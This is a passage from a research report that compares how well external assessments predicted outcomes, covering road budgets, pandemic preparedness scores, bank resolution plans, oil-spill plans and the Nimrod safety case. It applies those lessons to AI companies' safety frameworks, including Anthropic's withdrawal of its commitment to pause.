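Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it began. On average, the earlier projects went 13% over budget and the later ones came in 10.8% under, while the share that went over fell from 72% to 27%. They concluded that the scheme had reduced overruns but not made the agency's estimates more accurate, because the errors were now almost as large in the other direction. The consultants' own estimates were more accurate than the agency's.

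This conclusion may be a little harsh. A limit that should be enough in 85% of cases is meant to leave money unspent most of the time, so an average underspend does not by itself show poor forecasting. The results also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 21.5 to 17.2 percentage points. However, part of the fall in overruns may come from larger reserves rather than better planning.

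Odeck and colleagues looked at projects of other sizes to see whether road projects had improved generally. Average overruns barely changed for projects costing less than 100 million kroner, which supports the view that the scheme made a difference. But larger projects that fell below the threshold for review also seem to have improved. Reforms at the roads agency could explain this, or its staff may have become more careful on all their larger projects.

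| Projects | Number | Average result against budget | Share over budget | Intended share over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, after 2003 | 39 | +5.3% | 38% | 50% |
| United States, after 2003 | 68 | +7.7% | 47% | 30% |
| Norway, before review | 18 | +13.0% | 72% | Not given |
| Norway, after review | 22 | −10.8% | 27% | About 15% |

A 2013 study cited by Odeck and colleagues also found that 80% of 40 projects under the scheme, in roads, rail, defence and other sectors, finished within Parliament's spending limit. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) likewise concludes that combining better estimating methods with outside review can significantly reduce overruns. Overrun rates of 20% and 27% are far below the international figure of 86%, though the average overrun on Norwegian roads was already fairly small before the scheme.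 Both rates are higher than the roughly 15% the spending limits were meant to allow, so the reviewed budgets may still be slightly optimistic, although samples this small could produce this gap by chance.

### What the wider evidence adds

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting and found mostly favourable but mixed results. The method improved cost forecasts in a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, especially before the design was complete. Once planners had detailed designs, other statistical methods did better. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method because existing forecasts were good. In a case study of a Danish megaproject, it did not improve the estimate, which the researcher attributed to the political process that produced the figures.

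Much of the favourable evidence comes from hindcasting, in which researchers apply the method to finished projects and check whether it would have been more accurate than the original estimate. As Park points out, nobody involved in those projects could react to the forecast. Sponsors who want their project approved can resist a live forecast. Kahneman told Park that the method should reduce deception as well as optimism, provided an independent agency does the check. Flyvbjerg had been less hopeful about cases where political pressure was the main problem.

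Appraisal can also improve results by stopping bad projects. *Managing Megaprojects* (Groom and Armendariz, 2021) reports that only 64% of the major projects in South Korea's preliminary assessment proved economically and socially feasible. In Chile, between 54% and 67% passed on first submission, depending on the year. The reviewers were therefore willing to reject projects, but these figures can't establish whether they rejected the right ones, because nobody can observe how a rejected project would have performed.

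Too much caution can also stop good projects. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulties can be useful, because people also underestimate their ability to overcome them and would otherwise never start. Flyvbjerg objects that Hirschman studied only about 11 projects and deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. The fear of losing good projects is still reasonable. Cantarelli and colleagues studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and report that reference class forecasting would have screened out some that lost money but also some that were worth building, with no overall economic gain.

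The evidence supports independent appraisal more clearly than any particular formula. Approved budgets became more realistic in both Britain and Norway, but neither country chose the projects to review at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. There is also little evidence outside construction. A 2017 review that Cantarelli and colleagues cite found no statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness beyond engineering projects.

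### What carries over to a document of promises

The most useful habit to borrow is to check how similar promises turned out before judging how convincing the new one sounds. A company that promises to have strong security ready before its next model may have a detailed and sincere plan, but so did the builders of many railways that opened late. Assessors can check the company's confidence against its own record of meeting deadlines and the records of other organisations, although it is far from obvious which organisations are similar enough to compare.

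Norway's rules for choosing reviewers would also work well for AI. The ministry that controls the money picks the consultants, and nobody who helped to prepare a project may review it. Under that rule, SaferAI could not have graded G42's framework, which it had helped to write. The consultants also produce their own estimate instead of only commenting on the agency's, and Parliament sees it before deciding. An equivalent for AI would be for outsiders to judge, before a company releases a model, whether the model has reached a threshold. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close in depth, but Anthropic controlled the access and redacted much of the evidence.

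A fixed baseline matters at least as much for promises as for budgets. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before activating it, so its conduct looks better against the final wording than against the earlier wording. An assessor can save a dated copy of the framework and judge later conduct against it, and record separately whether each change had a good reason. Otherwise a company can improve its apparent record by rewriting a promise shortly before it falls due, much as a later baseline makes a construction overrun look smaller.

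AI companies could also adopt a safeguard from Norway's divided budget, under which an agency cannot spend the reserve on its own authority. Companies generally decide for themselves when to use the exceptions in their frameworks, but they could agree to obtain an outside body's consent first.

A 40% uplift makes sense for a budget because cost is a single quantity and more money covers the shortfall, but no equivalent percentage can be added to a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An assessor might be able to correct dated commitments by expecting delays similar to past ones, but this would not show whether the finished safeguard was strong enough.

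Megaproject researchers can also compare a project's budget with its final cost, so Norway could learn from only 40 roads whether its budgets had become more realistic. A weak AI safeguard may produce no such evidence, because a filter that would fail against a skilled attacker can look as good as a sound one until one tries it.

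## How well have assessments of emergency plans predicted what happened in the emergency?

An emergency plan, like a safety framework, has to be judged before the event it covers, which may be years away. Once the event happens, researchers can compare the judgement with the outcome. COVID-19 let them do this for almost every country at once, and the bank failures of 2023 let them do it for plans that regulators had received only months earlier. Favourable assessments were usually a weak guide to what happened, although many of the researchers who first concluded this about COVID-19 had tested the assessments badly.

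### Scoring countries for an epidemic

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published the first edition on October 24, 2019. Yamey and Wenham, in *The U.S. and U.K. Were the Two Best Prepared Nations*, note that this was 45 days before the first suspected case of COVID-19.

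Researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They sorted the answers into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and how effective the government is. They gave each country a score from 0 to 100 in each category and overall. The average was slightly over 40, according to NACCHO's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index*.

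The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, with a score of 83.5 (GHS Index, *United States*). It scored 98.2 for detection and reporting, compared with a world average of 41.9. It later lost more than a million people to COVID-19.

The overall score of the United States concealed some serious weaknesses. In 2019, the country scored 100 for response planning but 0 for exercising its response plans. Rapid response was a category of seven equally weighted indicators, so the zero lowered the score for that category by about 14 points but the overall score by fewer than three. GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) gives the country 33.5 for access to healthcare, against a world average of 55.2. This indicator made up one forty-second of the 2021 total, so a perfect mark would have raised the overall score by only 1.6 points.

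In April 2020, GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020) answered the index's critics by arguing that the United States' first place did not mean it was adequately prepared, because no country was. This was a fair defence, since Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) had given the same warning when the index was announced. Many readers had taken a high rank as a sign of safety. A reader could make the same mistake with Anthropic, which ranked first among AI companies with a score of 34%.

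### Why better-prepared countries seemed to do worse

Researchers began comparing the scores with death rates within months. If preparation saves lives, countries with higher scores should have fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which used data up to July 2020, instead found a positive correlation of 0.31 between the scores and deaths per million people. The correlation for the World Health Organization's assessment of countries' readiness was 0.37. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

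These comparisons had two large flaws. First, countries with good laboratories and reliable death records count a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, and those countries also score well on the index. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 2,000 per million and records 20%. The official figures would be 900 and 400, so the well-prepared country would appear to have more than twice the death rate of the other when it actually had half. Second, high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people.

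How well the index appeared to predict death rates also depended on when researchers tested it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of +0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

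### What changed when researchers adjusted the data

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both flaws for 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting, they used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which are deaths from all causes above the normal number. To deal with age, they calculated how many COVID-19 deaths each country would have had if people had died at the American rate for their age group, and divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A result of 2 means the country had twice as many excess deaths as its age structure would predict at American rates.

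| Study | Countries | Measure of deaths | Correlation with GHS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* | Worldwide | Reported, to mid-2020 | +0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Larger EU countries and UK | Reported, early pandemic | +0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Larger EU countries and UK | Reported, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess, 2020–2021, not adjusted for age | +0.11 |
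| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess, 2020–2021, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

Adjusting for age turned a negligible positive correlation into a moderate negative one, which remained after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. A second study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. Adjusting for missing data changed this to 7% fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% fewer, a result of borderline statistical significance.

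The reversal is progress, but it does not fully vindicate the index. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The excess-death estimates came from one research institute's model, and Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce the result with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped create the index. Their main analysis also used the 2021 edition, whose makers had already seen much of the pandemic.

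A later study is a better test of prediction because it used the 2019 scores. In a briefing on the study, PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality, but only in non-island countries. Islands could close their borders more easily, which may have mattered more than anything the index measured.

The index may also have measured wealth and good government more than preparation. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not significant in either group. These smaller samples could miss a modest effect,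 so the result does not overturn the larger study. But the detailed results of Ledesma and colleagues also fit this explanation, with a correlation with deaths of −0.60 for government effectiveness and only −0.23 for having a national emergency plan.

A score that predicts outcomes well on average can still be wrong about the case people care about most. *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* (Nuzzo and Ledesma, 2023) found that better-prepared countries generally had lower mortality, but that the United States was a clear outlier among the highly prepared ones.

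### How to test a score fairly

Tests of grades for AI safety frameworks will face the same problem with missing data. As with the earlier table of promises, counting known lapses could make the most open company look worst, just as good record-keeping made deaths look high in well-prepared countries. A fair test would count only events that every company must report or that outsiders can detect without a company's help.

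Researchers also need to choose the details of the test in advance. The GHS results changed with the date, the source of the death figures, the adjustment for age and the choice of countries. Each choice was defensible, and a researcher who made them after seeing the data could have supported almost any conclusion. For AI frameworks, researchers would need to name the outcome and the date of the comparison before anyone knows the result.

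### Bank resolution plans

A resolution plan, often called a living will, describes how a large bank could fail without causing a wider crisis. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly review plans that show how a banking group could go through a rapid and orderly bankruptcy. They call a serious flaw a deficiency, which the bank must correct, and a lesser one a shortcoming. The FDIC separately collects plans from large insured banks. According to the FDIC (2023), these must show how it could take over the bank, give depositors timely access to their insured money and keep creditors' losses low.

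Silicon Valley Bank submitted its first plan of this second type in December 2022, and the FDIC needed about four months to review one. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, before the FDIC had finished. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) reports that the plan did not list potential buyers for the whole bank or describe the cash the bank would need in a crisis. The FDIC division that handles failed banks got access to the plan only the day before the failure. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had not yet had to submit a plan. Silicon Valley Bank would probably have filed its first plan in 2019 if the FDIC had not suspended the requirement between 2018 and 2021.

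Regulators never graded this plan, so the case is a poor test of how well they grade plans, but it is a better test of the FDIC's own preparations. The FDIC's typical timeline allowed for months of closer monitoring, followed by up to 90 days of final preparation. It had one day to prepare for Silicon Valley Bank's failure and two for Signature's. In November 2022, a senior FDIC official had warned that a large regional bank would probably fail through a rapid loss of deposits, but the agency's guidance did not allow for a failure this fast.

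Some of the FDIC's preparations worked well. Several of its divisions had written template documents for a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer, which helped it set up bridge banks promptly for both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. It sold most of Silicon Valley Bank's business within 16 days. Its planning for Signature was less useful. In November 2022, FDIC staff had discussed how Signature might fail and concluded that they would probably liquidate it, but the FDIC ended up protecting all its depositors and transferring most of its deposits to another bank.

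### A green light for Credit Suisse

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, rates large banks' crisis preparations with a traffic-light system. Credit Suisse was green in every category at the end of 2022, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), and FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023) describes the bank's Swiss emergency plan as "ready to implement". Less than three months into 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover of Credit Suisse by its rival UBS.

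Credit Suisse's recovery plan, one of three documents meant to deal with a crisis at the bank, described how the bank would save itself. FINMA had approved the plan, but had checked only that it met the legal requirements, not that it would work. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) found that the bank could not carry out some of the measures as planned and had been too optimistic about the effects of many others. The bank's managers also rejected some measures because of the bad publicity or the cost to future earnings.

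Credit Suisse's emergency plan would have kept deposits and payments running in Switzerland while the rest of the group went bankrupt. Under the resolution plan, which FINMA had written itself, shareholders would have lost everything and some of the bank's debt would have become shares, raising its capital by about 73 billion francs. Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025) notes that the authorities decided against both. FINMA had the resolution documents ready to sign on March 19, 2023, but judged a takeover less risky than the first restructuring of a bank of this size. The resolution plan also mainly addressed a shortage of capital, whereas Credit Suisse was running out of cash because its clients had lost confidence. The restructuring would have brought in no cash, so the state would still have had to lend the bank money under emergency law.

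It is hard to say whether FINMA's positive assessments were wrong. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls the resolution plan an "executable alternative", and foreign regulators had confirmed that they were ready to support it. But the Board, an international body of financial authorities, prepared its review in consultation with the authorities that had handled the crisis, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the plan had been used. FINMA had assessed whether the plan could be carried out, but had not forecast whether the authorities would choose to use it or whether it would restore confidence.

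American regulators had been more critical. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies Announce Results of Resolution Plan Review* (December 16, 2022) covered 71 banking groups and reported deficiencies only at Credit Suisse, in its cash flow forecasting and the governance of its American operations. Although lack of cash brought the bank down, this is weak evidence that the review predicted its failure. Clients had already withdrawn huge sums that October, so the regulators knew the bank was in trouble, and they were assessing its ability to forecast its cash needs rather than the danger of a run.

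The most useful preparation was made late and was not part of the recovery plan. After the October withdrawals, FINMA made Credit Suisse prepare for an emergency sale and set up a virtual data room where a buyer could inspect its accounts. The bank resisted, and FINMA had to intervene several times. FINMA says these preparations allowed UBS to complete the takeover agreement within five days.

### Oil-spill plans and the case for scepticism

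The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the local oil terminal, had a state-approved spill plan. The plan called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours. It took more than twelve, because the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service and crews had unloaded it. Alyeska had planned mainly for spills of one or two thousand barrels and considered a 200,000-barrel spill highly unlikely.

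In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a large oil spill from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's federally approved spill plan for the region listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and named an expert who had died in 2005. These errors suggest that neither BP nor the regulator had read the plan carefully. More importantly, BP claimed it could call on equipment able to recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released about 60,000 barrels a day at first, roughly an eighth of that, yet skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the oil. The claimed capacity came from a regulatory formula based on the equipment's rated pumping speed, not from trials in such conditions.

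*Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, calls plans of this sort "fantasy documents", meaning plans for controlling events that nobody has any real experience of controlling. Besides the Alaskan spill plans, the book covers plans for surviving a nuclear war and for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident. Clarke argues that organisations write such plans largely to persuade regulators and the public that they are in control. They make an unfamiliar danger look manageable by comparing it with a familiar one, for example by treating a huge oil spill as a larger version of a small one. The planners need not be lying, and may come to believe the plan themselves.

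The main weakness of this argument is its choice of cases. Clarke studied plans that had failed or that nobody had been able to test, and these cannot show how common empty plans are or whether their features cause failure. Suppose 80 out of 100 plans contain overconfident claims, and ten fail. About eight of the ten failed plans would contain such claims even if the claims made no difference. BP's plan, which became known a decade after the book, fits Clarke's description well, but people examined it closely only because of the spill. The FDIC's bridge-bank templates also show that planners can prepare usefully for a rare event, though the FDIC had long experience of closing smaller banks.

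If a plan rests on a comparison with a familiar problem, an assessor can still use Clarke's argument to ask for evidence that the same methods work at the new scale. AI companies have difficulty providing this evidence when they promise to contain future models with methods they have tried only on weaker ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Some AI developers now write them for their models. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the lawyer who led the official inquiry.

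The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the crash. It treated a catastrophic fire in that part of the aircraft as improbable, although design changes dating as far back as 1969 had created the danger. Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, extracts of which appear in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

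When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it did not tell its customer how much remained to be done. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, indicated its agreement without properly reading the reports. According to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the underlying cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for evidence against it.

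Haddon-Cave wrote with hindsight, and the Nimrod is another case that people studied because it failed. But the inquiry had access to documents and witnesses, so its account of how the reviewers went wrong is much stronger than a guess from the outcome. Having an independent reviewer did not prevent the failure. When a company's AI framework promises external review, an assessor should also find out what the reviewers will read, how long they will have, and whether they can refuse to sign.

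### What separated useful plans from empty ones

The evidence is strongest for having resources in place before the emergency. The Alaskan barge was unavailable when needed, while the bridge-bank templates and the Credit Suisse data room already existed and saved days. COVID-19 data offer some broader support. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between deaths and the capacity of hospitals and clinics, stronger than for any indicator of planning. This may partly reflect wealth, since richer countries have more hospitals.

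The evidence that rehearsing emergency plans helps is mixed. The FDIC had proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank but had not held one by March 2023, and its divisions then duplicated work and sent conflicting messages. FINMA held a real-time exercise with Credit Suisse in November 2022, involving 70 people from foreign authorities, and the bank produced good data for valuing its assets. But the correlation between exercising response plans and COVID-19 deaths was only −0.12 and not statistically significant. Its plausible range is about −0.27 to +0.03, so a modest benefit is possible. The indicator for exercises is also crude, because it records whether certain exercises took place but not what anyone learned from them.

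An exercise can reveal a problem without solving it. In 2019, the American government ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of an influenza pandemic that began in China. Officials found confusion about which agency was in charge, and much the same confusion hampered the response to COVID-19 a few months later. An assessor should therefore ask whether an organisation has held an exercise and what it changed after the last one.

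The evidence is weakest for naming a decision-maker in advance, although the idea is sensible. The closest indicator in the GHS Index, which covers emergency response operations, had almost no correlation with COVID-19 deaths (−0.03). The FDIC had created the role of Executive Lead to direct the handling of a failed bank, but its guidance did not specify who would make the appointment or how staff would be told. During the failures of 2023, some staff did not know who held the role or what that person could decide. The FDIC afterwards chose to use a committee instead, so its experience does not show that a single leader works best. It does support settling beforehand who will make decisions in an emergency and making sure that everyone involved knows. OpenAI's on-call staff faced such a decision in June 2026, when they let an evaluation continue despite a warning of suspicious activity.

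## What makes a company keep a promise once it becomes expensive?

When the crisis came, Credit Suisse's managers rejected parts of their own recovery plan because of the bad publicity and the cost to future earnings. They may have been sincere when they wrote it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how the best plan to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Economists call this time inconsistency.

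"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want people to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If everyone believed the announcement, nobody would build houses and the government would have nothing to protect. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build there anyway, and the government breaks its promise by building the defences.

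A promise to pause AI development has a similar weakness. The promise benefits the company immediately by reassuring recruits, customers and regulators. The company has to pause only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. By then it has already had much of the benefit, and it would lose business to its rivals by pausing.

Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied how people make promises believable when they will later have reason to break them. One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then reveal it if the victim talks. Schelling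 thought a company benefits in the same way from being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue.

### A condition for keeping a promise

These ideas can be put into a simple condition. A company that weighs costs and benefits will keep a promise when

C < p × F + V

C is what the company loses by keeping the promise, p is the chance that others detect a breach, and F is the penalty if they do, including fines and the loss of customers, staff and trust. V is the value the company places on keeping its word or avoiding the harm.

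California's SB 53 adds a fine of up to $1 million per violation to F, but delaying a model could cost a company far more. Anthropic's February 2026 funding announcement put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, or about $1.6 billion every six weeks. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, holding it back for six weeks would cost about $160 million in sales. That is about 160 times the maximum fine for one violation, and the expected fine is lower still if the violation might go undetected.

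The comparison is rough because revenue is not profit, some customers would buy later, and a court might find several violations. But these details are too small to close the gap, even for the smallest company the law covers. With revenue of $500 million, that company makes about $58 million in sales in six weeks, so a delay that lost 2% of them would cost more than the fine. The law probably matters more because it makes a breach easier to detect, and because a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost far more than the fine.

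A company can also escape a promise in ways the condition doesn't cover. It can rewrite the promise, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change and gives a reason. It then pays no fine, though the public can see the change. Or, since companies generally judge their own models, it can decide that a model has not quite reached the threshold. An expensive promise is therefore safe only if keeping it costs the company less than either alternative.

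### How often companies keep voluntary pledges

Corporate climate targets are a large sample of promises with deadlines. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. They found that 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on their targets, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met them.

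The success rate is 61% if the targets that disappeared all count as failures and 88% if they are left out. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because a company that has met its target has good reason to report it. The pandemic reduced economic activity in 2020, which may have helped some companies meet their targets.

Missing a target had almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and no significant effect on share prices or environmental ratings. Yet companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets. Because p × F was close to zero, the companies that met their targets must mostly have found them cheap to meet or wanted to meet them anyway. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to whether a company would keep a promise to stop developing its main product.

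The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer match, because rival companies jointly promised to make a dangerous business safer. The American industry association adopted it after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Members had to accept its principles, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for companies that ignored them.

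*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used American records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. More polluting companies were more likely to belong, and members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could use membership as cover when nobody punished them for failing to improve. The study can't rule out that the programme raised standards across the whole industry, including among non-members, but membership did not indicate that a company would do better than its competitors.

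Both cases suggest that an assessor should check whether a company has to report the outcome and whether anyone would react if it were bad, though neither case shows how often companies keep AI safety promises.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's commitment to pause is the best-documented case of an AI promise that became expensive. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet their safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

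Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, with tests designed to give a warning well before the danger level. If a test gave a warning and the necessary security was not ready, training would stop. It could resume only once Anthropic had put the security in place or shown that the test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

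Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", which was sensible because a company that has prepared for a pause loses less by pausing. The corresponding passages in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, mention procedures, exercises and warning staff that a pause might happen, but not finances. That version also let the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve quicker interim protections if these gave the same level of assurance, so that harsher restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

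Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors. In 2023, it wrote that the danger posed by rivals' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed itself to loosen its rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any rival with weaker protections that posed a serious risk. An ordinary commercial race could meet that condition.

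Many people nevertheless understood the commitment as firm. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects some of the evidence. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He later said he had meant only that the policy set out where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

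Both readings have some support in the text. The 2023 policy let the board change it, but Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting tests. Few readers would have taken that as a warning that the company might remove the commitment to pause.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave two main reasons. He did not expect other companies to follow if Anthropic paused, and thought some would treat it as an opportunity. He also thought a pause might not persuade governments to act, because Anthropic might be unable to show that its models were dangerous. More than nine months after switching on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and despite a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

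Karnofsky's other reason was that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The next level of security was supposed to stop states from stealing model weights, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He described enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

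The second argument matters more for judging frameworks. If a company decides when a consequence applies, a harsher consequence gives it more reason not to notice that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research is consistent with this, since it came after the company had removed most of the harsh consequences. But a single case can't show that Anthropic would have stayed silent under the old rules, and its research had sped up in the meantime, which could also explain the announcement.

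The argument does not show that dropping the pause was the only remedy. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have prevented the company from ignoring a crossing, but pausing while rivals continued would have remained a disadvantage, so Karnofsky's first reason would still have applied.

### The critics' reply

Several of the sharpest critics agreed that Anthropic should not carry out the old policy. Habryka called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought the company should never have published it and should be held to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz took a similar view and credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as too rigid to revise, and Mowshowitz answered that their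 anger was the enforcement mechanism. In the condition above, public anger made up most of F, so a company that persuades people not to be angry about broken promises weakens its next promise.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that a commitment is only useful if people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the promise had played some role in recruitment and that the company had made its commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. But Thomas said the voluntary commitments had been meant to make regulation more likely, by showing that such commitments worked.

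Thomas also revealed that staff could see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 as far back as January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions containing the old commitment, in March and May. The early discussions don't show that the company had already decided, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. Still, readers of the March 2025 policy had no way of knowing that people inside the company were already considering a replacement.

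Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's withdrawal of the commitment, because without it the company would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing its options. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred an honest withdrawal to either. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they noted that it had not lowered any existing safeguards.

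Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. These promises would require little sacrifice, so Anthropic would be much more likely to keep them. Their largest remaining worry was that other companies would copy the retreat without adding the roadmap and risk reports that Anthropic had introduced to compensate.

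### What rivals' behaviour excuses

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their promises depend on competitors.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must do in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless state programme | Consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
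| Anthropic, since February 2026 | By default, unless it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals can show they are safe | Explain its reasoning in risk reports |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
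| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |

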